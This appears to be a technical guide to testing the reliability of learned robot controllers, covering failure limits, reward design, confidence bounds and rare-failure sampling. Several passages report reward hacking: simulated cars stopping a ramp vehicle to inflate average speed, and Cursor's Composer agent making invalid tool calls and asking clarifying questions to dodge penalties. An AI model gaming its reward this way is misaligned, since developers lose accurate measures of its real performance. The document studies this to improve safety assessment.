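The 2025 slides say the 55% result came from heavy wind and that the drone kept its distance in the baseline runs. The 2026 paper gives a fuller account. It calls the same wind medium and reports that the drone came too close even in calm air. According to the slides, adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The paper describes this retraining but gives no results for it.

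The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. They define coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). The tests were more useful for finding hazards, since they showed that the training had not included wind.

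### Judging whole trajectories

The hazard analysis lets the assessor define the set $F$ of trajectories that contain a failure. For the yard robot, a crossing could count as dangerous if the robot is ever moving while a person or vehicle is less than half a metre away. With $v_t$ for its speed at step $t$ and $d_t$ for the distance in metres to the nearest person or vehicle, the requirement is

$$p_F(\pi) \le p_{\max}, \qquad F=\{\tau : v_t>0 \text{ and } d_t<0.5 \text{ for some } t\}$$

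A limit on wrong actions cannot replace a limit on dangerous crossings. At ten actions a second, a one-minute crossing contains 600 actions. Suppose at most one crossing in 1,000 may be dangerous. If every wrong action leads to danger, only about one action in 600,000 can be wrong. If the robot recovers from 999 errors in 1,000, about one action in 600 can be wrong. A limit on single actions could therefore be a thousand times too strict or too loose, depending on how often the robot recovers.

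Other requirements, such as delivery within three minutes or a limit on total time in an unsafe zone, have no equivalent for a single action. Late deliveries and collisions also need separate limits. If a single limit allowed 1% of crossings to fail in either way, a robot that was never late could collide on 1% of crossings and still meet the limit.

### Keeping the requirement separate from the reward

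The reward may look like a ready-made measure of failure, because the developers have already written it and can compute it for every run. However, the risk it tolerates may be far too high. In the forklift lane example, arriving earns 10 points and crashing costs 50. A robot that stays at the dock earns 0. If a robot crashes with probability $q$ and otherwise arrives without waiting, it scores the same as one that stays at the dock when

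$$10(1-q)-50q=0, \qquad q=\tfrac{1}{6}$$

Driving therefore earns more points than staying parked even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. Lowering the break-even crash rate to one in a million would require a penalty of about 10 million points.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed parked. Under the strictest of the nine, driving was still worthwhile for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by the paper's rough estimate. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.)

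A mild penalty can be a good choice, since a very large one may teach an unskilled policy never to move. Keeping the safety requirement separate from the reward lets developers adjust the reward without changing the standard the robot has to meet. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the low reliability of an underwater docking robot to training that favoured speed and left out safety.

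Testing with the reward would also miss reward hacking, because the agent gets its high score by exploiting a flaw in that same reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) quotes a formal version of the idea by Skalse and colleagues. If $\hat J$ is the expected return under the reward used in training and $J^*$ the expected return under the true objective, the training reward is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

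$$\hat J(\pi)>\hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)<J^*(\pi')$$

The lane reward with a crash penalty of 40 is hackable if the true objective is to avoid crashes, because "always go" scores higher than "wait for clear". The definition does not cover whether training will find the worse policy or how much harm that policy would do.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a case in which agents learned to exploit a flaw in the reward. In a simulation of a highway where cars join from a ramp, the aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to slow the highway traffic slightly so that a car could merge. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, but the average commute became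 longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The paper tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Optimising the reward harmed the true objective in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the damage appeared suddenly as the networks grew. A safe result with a small network is therefore weak evidence that a larger one trained on the same reward will be safe.

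Reward hacking also occurs in products. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor used to discard training examples in which its coding agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor discovered the second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

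### Choosing the unit of demand

A failure probability also needs a unit, such as a crossing, an hour or a mile. The table, adapted from Dong and colleagues, compares three kinds of system.

| | Conventional safety software | Image classifier | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | One request to the software | One image | One starting state and the run that follows |
| Failure | A failure that affects safety | A wrong label that affects safety | A failure that leads to a hazard, such as a crash |
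| Correct outcome | Behaviour that meets the specification or that an observer accepts | The label of a known image, also for slight variations of it | No possible path from the starting state enters an unsafe area |
| Measure | Probability of failure per random demand | Probability of misclassification per random image | Probability of a crash per random starting state |

For a learned controller, the comparison assumes that the starting states are independent, but not the steps that follow.

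An episode is a convenient unit when the task has a clear beginning and end. A controller that runs a gas plant continuously has no natural episodes, so its failure limit might be set per hour of operation. A limit per kilometre suits a road vehicle. If a crossing takes one minute and covers 150 metres, one failure in a million crossings equals 60 failures per million hours of driving, or about 6.7 per million kilometres.

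These conversions hold only while speed and route stay the same. If a new policy takes two minutes per crossing and fails just as often per crossing, its hourly failure rate is half as high, but the site still has as many failures for the same number of parcels. A limit per crossing avoids this problem. But if people are in danger whenever the robot is among them, the slower policy exposes them for longer, so the assessor may also need a limit on exposure time.

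### Describing the conditions and how often they occur

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the limit applies. Each condition needs a range that someone can check. For the yard, these might be a dry or wet surface; zero to three moving forklifts; daylight, dusk or floodlights; and a loaded or empty robot. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, requires evidence that tests cover the whole domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing each condition into ranges and listing the combinations that no test has reached. In their example, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they removed about 60% of the combinations as impossible or irrelevant to safety, such as those where two aircraft are too far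 apart in height to collide within the next few seconds. The method counts a combination as covered after a single test, however common that combination is in use, so estimating the failure rate also requires an operational profile.

Usage records can supply that profile. Suppose a log contains 1,000 crossings by human-driven vehicles: 700 in dry daylight, 200 in rain and 100 at dusk. These are the shares from the earlier example, so the failure probability is again 0.0035. If the true shares were 68%, 20% and 12%, the failure probability would be 0.0039.

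A sample of 1,000 independent crossings would estimate the share of crossings at dusk to within about two percentage points. But at 200 crossings a day, the log covers only five days, so it provides very little evidence of how often it rains in a year. A condition missing from the log can also matter. If snow fell during 0.3% of crossings and the robot failed in half of those crossings, this would add 0.0015 to the failure probability, an increase of more than 40%.

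For measurements such as distance or brightness, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use kernel density estimation. This method places a small smooth curve $K$ over each of the $n$ recorded values $X_j$ and averages the curves:

$$\widehat{Op}(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of each curve. Zhao and colleagues then divide the possible inputs into small cells, multiply each cell's failure probability by its probability in use, and add up the results. They warn that training data may give the wrong profile, because developers often balance the data to include enough examples of every category. A simulator has the same problem if it makes rain as common as sunshine.

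For an agent, the profile should describe the starting conditions and the behaviour of the surroundings, but not the states the agent then visits, which depend on its policy. Dong and colleagues built the profile for their docking robot from random starting positions and checked that it stabilised as they added samples. This suggests that they had enough samples, but it does not show that real missions start from similar positions.

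### Allocating a failure budget

Suppose the site tolerates one collision in ten years and the robot makes 50,000 crossings a year. The limit for the whole system is then one collision in 500,000 crossings, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per crossing. The assessor allocates half of this to collisions caused by brakes, sensors and anything else outside the learned policy, which leaves 10⁻⁶ per crossing for the policy.

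A frozen network with fixed outputs always gives the same response to the same input, so it may seem odd to give it a failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, justifies this by the variation in the inputs: a component fails with a certain probability because it meets certain situations with a certain probability. (Aviation practice normally sets such numbers only for hardware and relies on a strict development process for software.)

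If the robot has no backup, the cautious assumption is that every dangerous crossing ends in a collision, so the policy's limit is 10⁻⁶. Now add an emergency brake with its own sensor. Its coverage $c$ is the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents a collision. The collision probability is

$$p_{\text{collision}}=p_F(\pi)\,(1-c)$$

With $c$ = 0.99, the policy may create a dangerous situation in one crossing in 10,000. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 crossings with no dangerous situation, compared with three million if there were no backup. At 50,000 crossings a year, collecting this evidence would take seven months instead of 60 years.

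The calculation assumes that the brake works equally well whatever caused the danger. Suppose that low sun blinds both the robot's camera and the brake's sensor in 5% of dangerous situations. The brake then fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95% of dangerous situations.

| Assumption about the backup | Limit on dangerous crossings |
|---|---|
| No backup | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Backup fails in 1% of cases, whatever the cause | 1 in 10,000 |
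| The same backup, but low sun blinds both sensors in 5% of cases | About 1 in 60,000 |

### Testing the independence assumption

Independence can also fail within a single component. Pai considers a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The system is limited to one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours, and the learned component's share of that limit allows it to miss a sign in one taxi operation in 5,000. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If misses are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 10% of images will cause the component to miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the component's limit.

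But consecutive images of the same sign are very similar. In the extreme case, the detector recognises the sign in all 12 images or in none. If it misses 10% of images, it then also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit per sign. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, assumes independence only to set the requirement, and says that verification must use realistic sequences. The limit per sign must therefore still apply alongside the limit per image.

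Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli directly tested the independence assumption behind backup credit in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning and paired it with an emergency-braking monitor that used a separate laser sensor. They tested the car at five stages of training, with 2,400 scenarios per stage. The table shows the results for two of these stages in the lightest traffic.

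| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The driving policy improved considerably, but the car as a whole did not, because the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. With twice as many other vehicles, the later policy crashed 26% less often than the earlier one without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all traffic levels, combining the new policy's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage gave an estimate of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

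Terrosi and colleagues used an immature car that crashed far more often than any real product could, and they stress that their numbers do not apply to other systems. But simple arithmetic can show the same mechanism. Suppose the yard robot creates 100 dangerous situations per million crossings. In 95 of them, the forklift is in plain view and the brake always works. The other five occur at a blind corner, and the brake fails in one of them. Coverage is then 99%, with one collision per million crossings.

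Retraining then removes 90 of the dangerous situations in plain view but none at the corner. The policy now creates only ten dangerous situations per million crossings, but one still leads to a collision, so coverage has fallen from 99% to 90%. An assessor who reused the 99% figure would predict 0.1 collisions per million crossings, a tenth of the true rate.

The collision probability formula remains correct if the assessor measures coverage on the dangerous situations that the current policy creates. The requirement should therefore specify the policy version and the backup it was tested with. After each update, the assessor has to measure coverage again or calculate the collision probability as if there were no backup.

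## Running trials and reading the results

The most direct way to check a limit on the failure probability is to run the frozen policy many times and count the failures. In the previous section, the yard robot with an emergency brake was allowed to create a dangerous situation in at most one crossing in 10,000, and confirming that took about 30,000 crossings. A short calculation gives that number and shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows as the limit gets lower.

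### How many episodes a limit requires

As before, $n$ independent episodes with failure probability $p$ all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the assessor makes $n$ large enough that a policy exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting through:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 100, this gives −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the trial needs 299 episodes. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the number of episodes needed is roughly $3/p$.

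In a test at 95% confidence, a policy that fails more often than the limit allows has at most a 5% chance of passing. A policy that passes may not have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what share of the tested policies were bad.

If the plan tolerates up to $k$ failures, the assessor adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $k$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

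| Failures allowed | Limit of 1 in 100 | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

Allowing one failure makes the trial about 58% longer, but the trial is less likely to reject a good policy. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 100 episodes and the policy fails once in 1,000. The policy has a 74% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure, so the trial would reject about one such policy in four. With 473 episodes and one failure allowed, its chance of passing is 92%.

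The assessor has to choose the row before the trial starts. If the assessor plans for 299 episodes but continues to 473 after one failure, a policy exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Continuing to 628 after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. An assessor who wants the option of continuing can divide the 5% in advance. For example, the assessor might plan to accept the policy after 368 episodes without a failure, or after 555 with at most one. A policy at the limit then has a probability of no more than 2.5% of passing at each of these two points.

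### Exact intervals

After a trial, the same sum gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The assessor enters the observed $n$ and $k$ and solves for the $p$ at which the sum equals 0.05. One failure in 299 episodes gives a bound of 1.6%. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a safe default for pass-or-fail results because its true confidence never falls below the stated level.

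The textbook interval based on the normal curve has no such guarantee, and its width is zero when no trial fails. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the success rate were known exactly. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson interval, a better approximation, as 72% to 100% for the same data. The exact two-sided interval starts at 69%.

Published bounds can also differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of almost 17%. That limit comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between both ends. The bound of 14% given earlier for the delivery drone's 20 successes is also correct, but it is one-sided, so the whole 5% is on the side that matters for safety.

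GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use exact bounds in *CORE-RL* to accept or reject policies that a supplier delivers as a sealed program. They tested 12 policies in simulation, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. An episode failed if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. To pass, a policy had to keep the bound on its failure rate below 5%. Only two policies passed under undisturbed conditions.

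One rejected policy, for a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of episodes, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. The gap between the two figures came partly from a correction for multiple tests. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence across all nine noise settings together, so they divided the 10% risk of error by nine. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. It would also have passed if they had judged missed goals (1.64%) and safety violations (3.00%) separately.

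The same number of episodes gave almost no guarantee about average reward. One policy had a mean reward of 21.7 under slight disturbance, but its guaranteed lower bound was −278. The bound is so low because the method has to allow for the full range of possible rewards, which is not a problem when counting failures.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume that each episode is a random draw from real use. Under the yard's profile of 70% dry daylight, 20% rain and 10% dusk, 299 crossings would include about 209 dry, 60 wet and 30 at dusk. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this assessment testing from debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible. The share of failures in a debugging session doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use, although importance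 sampling, covered in the next section, can correct for a known bias in how the cases were drawn. Even a proper trial can leave a rare condition poorly tested, since 30 crossings at dusk without a failure are compatible with a failure rate at dusk of up to 9.5%.

Steps within an episode are not independent trials. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings of 600 steps each and spends 300 of the 60,000 steps too close to a fence. The share of unsafe steps is 0.5%, and treating the steps as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.44% to 0.56%. But if all 300 unsafe steps come from three crossings in which the robot got stuck, the trial contains three failures in 100 crossings, and the exact 95% interval for the failure rate per crossing is 0.6% to 8.5%.

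Whole episodes can depend on each other too. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. In an extreme case, the yard robot's lens stays clean or dirty all day, so the day's 30 test crossings either all succeed or all fail. If all 300 crossings over ten days succeed, they count as only ten independent successes, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

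*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles less extreme cases by adding one unknown, the probability that an episode fails when the previous one failed. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100 and half of all failures are followed by another. Failures then come in clusters, with longer gaps between clusters, so a clean record is easier to get by luck. In this model the assessor needs 591 failure-free episodes instead of 299. Spreading episodes over different days and setups and restarting the system between them both reduce the problem.

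### Test miles for automated vehicles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle's rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table gives the mileage for this question and two harder ones.

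| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a vehicle is 20% better than human drivers, a trial of the length given in the bottom row has an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

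Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. They assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. That part of the argument depends on fleet size, since 2,500 vehicles would need only six months. But the larger fleet would still take about 20 years to drive 11 billion miles, and by then its software would have changed many times.

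### What prior evidence can buy

The mileage calculation leaves out everything the developer knew before the first test drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the calculation should include this knowledge, provided it does so cautiously.

Bayesian inference assigns a probability distribution to the unknown failure rate and updates it as results arrive. Normally the assessor has to supply a complete distribution at the start. Few people can justify one, and the result depends heavily on it when a trial produces no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$". It then considers every distribution that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

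For a trial without failures, the least favourable distribution puts the whole prior confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the limit $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}}$$

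Zhao and colleagues set the goal $\epsilon$ at a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, the same claim requires 476 million miles, compared with 275 million when no prior knowledge is used.

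The same formula applies to the yard robot, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 crossings and a goal of 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Crossings without failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 51,900 |
| 50% | About 29,700 |
| 90% | About 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly as many crossings as the classical formula requires. One who starts at 95% needs none, because the prior already supports the claim. The argument therefore depends less on the trials than on where $\theta$ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would moderate $\theta$ using the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Confidence in the neural network itself is much harder to justify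 this way. No amount of testing can support a claim stronger than the goal $\epsilon$ unless the assessor adds further prior evidence.

A failure during the trial also increases the number of crossings required by more than in the classical calculation. The least favourable distribution now puts the optimistic belief at the lowest failure rate considered possible, where a failure would be extremely unlikely, so a failure is strong evidence against that belief. Suppose hardware faults mean the robot's failure rate cannot be below one in a billion crossings. With 90% prior confidence and one failure, the robot then needs about 123,000 crossings in total, compared with 47,437 in the classical calculation. A strong prior therefore helps only if the trial has no failures.

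Like the classical formula, the method assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues extend it to vehicles that have changed, and a later section covers retraining. One of the researchers behind this work concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Variation between training runs

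The calculations so far concern one finished policy. Research papers on reinforcement learning more often report how well a training algorithm performs, which requires different trials.

Training involves chance because the network starts with random weights, the agent tries random actions and the environment responds unpredictably. A number called the random seed fixes the sequence of random choices the program makes. A developer who trains ten times with ten seeds gets ten different policies. Running one of them for 10,000 episodes teaches the developer a great deal about that policy but very little about what the next training run will produce.

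In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms. Many papers at the time compared methods on five runs or fewer.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Chan and colleagues proposed measuring variation in performance by its dispersion and risk. Dispersion is the width of the middle half of the results (the interquartile range). Risk is the average of the worst few results (conditional value at risk). Computed across training runs, these measures show how much the outcome depends on the seed. Within a single run, they show how much performance fluctuates during training and how far it drops after a peak,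 which matters for a policy that keeps learning after deployment. Chan and colleagues also applied both measures to repeated episodes of one fixed policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends comparing algorithms by their interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. The paper uses bootstrap intervals to show the uncertainty. The analyst draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recomputes this mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting means form the interval.

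Suppose eight training runs produce policies that succeed in 31%, 90%, 93%, 94%, 95%, 96%, 96% and 97% of crossings. The mean is 86.5%, the interquartile mean is 94.5%, and the average of the worst quarter is 60.5%. The interquartile mean is sensible for choosing between algorithms, because one unlucky run should not determine the choice. It is the wrong measure for safety because it discards the run that succeeded in only 31% of crossings.

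Current practice is uneven. *Physical AI* repeats the advice to report intervals and interquartile means. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video-language model, used three seeds and 20 test episodes in simulation, and one seed and 10 test episodes on the real robot. *LLMs as MDP Designers* counts ten complete training runs as its ten trials, so its interval of 72% to 100% describes how often the whole training process works, not how often any one of the resulting policies succeeds.

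A mean over several policies can also hide a dangerous one. Suppose a site requires every robot to fail in less than 1% of crossings, and it trains ten robots with different seeds. Nine fail in 0.1% of crossings and one in 5%, for an average of 0.59%. If each robot makes 300 test crossings, the pooled trial will have about 18 failures in 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate will be 0.9%. The average meets the limit even though one robot fails five times as often as the site allows.

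Picking the policy with the best test record can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 policies all have a true failure rate of 5% and each runs 50 test episodes. Each policy has about an 8% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 80%. The developer then picks that policy and reports 50 successes out of 50, although it is no better than the others.

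The remedy is to run a new trial under conditions that were not used in the selection. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this with robots that follow hand-built decision rules instead of learned policies. The researchers ran the selected candidates and a reference policy on the same new scenarios and compared the results scenario by scenario. A candidate passed if the data showed, after a correction for testing several candidates, that it was at most five percentage points worse than the reference.

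### Testing with few hardware trials

Real robots are slow and expensive to test. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 30 trials as the usual number for a robot policy. If 30 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%.

A large total may combine many small sets of trials. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots to pour, fold towels, unscrew nuts and do other manual tasks, and recorded 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. If all the trials had tested one policy on one task, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%. But they covered 15 combinations of policy and task, and 13 of these had only 50 trials each, which gives a bound of 5.8% for each. The best-tested combination, which folded towels 250 times, has a bound of 1.2%. The perfect record also applies only to the conditions of the main trials. When the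 researchers changed the materials, surfaces or objects without retraining the policies, the average success rate was 90%.

Developers often need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, which can take even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. Sequential tests reduce the average number of trials by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

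Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed such a test, called STEP, for trials that either succeed or fail. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy, and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring an improvement, say 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly, so each pair of trials, one of each policy, adds 0.1 percentage points. Before the experiment starts, a computer works out which combinations of success counts justify stopping at each point without exceeding the risk allowed by then. During the experiment, the tester only has to look up the current counts.

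An evaluation of STEP compared two policies for a two-armed robot folding a red towel, one from early in training and the other from 70,000 training steps later. Each policy had 50 trials, ten from each of five starting arrangements. The early policy succeeded in 56% of its trials and the later one in 92%. STEP would have reached its decision after 19 trials of each policy, saving 62 of the 100 trials. With a maximum of 500 trials per policy instead of 50, it would have needed 23 of each. The policies learned by imitation, but the test works equally well for reinforcement learning when the outcome is success or failure.

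Policies with similar success rates are much harder to tell apart. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, none of the sequential tests reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues also repeated an ordinary fixed-size test after every trial, and its error rate exceeded the limit.

In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), Snyder, Badithela and colleagues extend sequential testing to partial credit and to returns. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running score $X$ that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old policy scores $r_0$ and the new one $r_1$, both between 0 and 1, it multiplies the score:

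$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big)$$

The weight $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and must be set before the pair is observed. The tester declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy is no better, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial without exceeding the 5% error limit.

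With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5 and only success or failure recorded, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5. Eight of these in a row are enough to reach 20. One pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves the score and raises the total number of wins needed to ten.

On five real-robot tasks with a full budget of 500 trials, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 286 trials, while STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 376. But a policy that completes more of each task on average may still fail more often, so an assessor with a limit on failures has to count failures. A comparison also doesn't establish how often the better policy fails. The later towel-folding policy was clearly better than the earlier one, but its four failures in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

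Comparing many policies also requires many more trials per pair. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and dividing a 5% risk of error equally among them leaves about 0.1% for each. AnyRank starts by dividing the risk, but when a pair is settled, it gives that pair's share to the remaining pairs. It also assigns new trials to the policies where they could settle a comparison soonest. Badithela and colleagues report up to 50% fewer hardware trials than with earlier methods that offer the same guarantee. The tester can use simulated trials to decide where to start, and a poor simulator slows the testing but does not invalidate the ranking.

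## Searching for failures that random trials miss

Random trials become impractical when failures are very rare. With $n$ independent episodes and a failure probability $p$, the estimated rate has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by $p$) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

If the yard robot fails in 1 crossing in 100,000, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 9.5% takes about 11 million crossings. At 50,000 crossings a year, that is 220 years, and even a simulator may be too slow. A directed search finds failures sooner by running the agent in conditions where they are more likely. Episodes then fail much more often than in real use, so the observed failure rate has to be corrected to estimate the real one.

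### Correcting for a biased sample

Importance sampling makes this correction. The assessor draws trajectories from a distribution $q$ that produces more failures than real use does, and gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat p_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}_F(\tau_i), \qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

An ideal sampler that made every failure 10,000 times more likely would raise the robot's failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and each failure would count as 1/10,000 of a failure in the estimate. In 1,000 episodes it would produce about 100 failures, which gives the same 9.5% relative error as 11 million random crossings.

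The yard's earlier profile shows how the weights work. The robot fails in 0.1% of dry crossings, 0.4% of wet ones and 2% of those at dusk. An assessor runs 10,000 crossings, most of them at dusk, and gets the average result:

| Condition | Share in use | Share in trial | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 70% | 20% | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Rain | 20% | 20% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
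| Dusk | 10% | 60% | 120 | 1/6 | 20 |

The robot fails in 1.3% of the trial crossings, but the weighted total is 35 in 10,000, which is the correct rate of 0.35%.

Finding more failures does not always improve the estimate. A random trial of the same length would find only 35 failures instead of 130, but both estimates have a relative error of about 17% because the biased trial includes so few dry crossings. The error is lowest when each condition is sampled in proportion to its share in use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. Here that means 45% dry, 26% wet and 29% at dusk, which lowers the error to 14%.

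### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A good sampler requires some idea of where the agent fails, but an agent that rarely fails provides few examples. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solve this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often.

For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions (if any), and whether the episode ended in failure. They then trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the first three.

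To find a failure, researchers drew thousands of random starting conditions and used a predictor to estimate the risk of failure from each. They ran the agent in the simulator only from the condition with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent failed. Checking thousands of conditions took little time because the predictor runs much faster than the simulator.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the real distribution and kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is its predicted risk. The agent runs from 20% of the conditions with a predicted risk of 4%, but from only 1% of those with a predicted risk of 0.01%. To correct for this uneven selection, each failure counts as $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$, which is 5 in the riskier group and 100 in the other. They then divided the weighted total by the number of runs and multiplied it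 by the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many random starting conditions, which can be computed without running the agent again.

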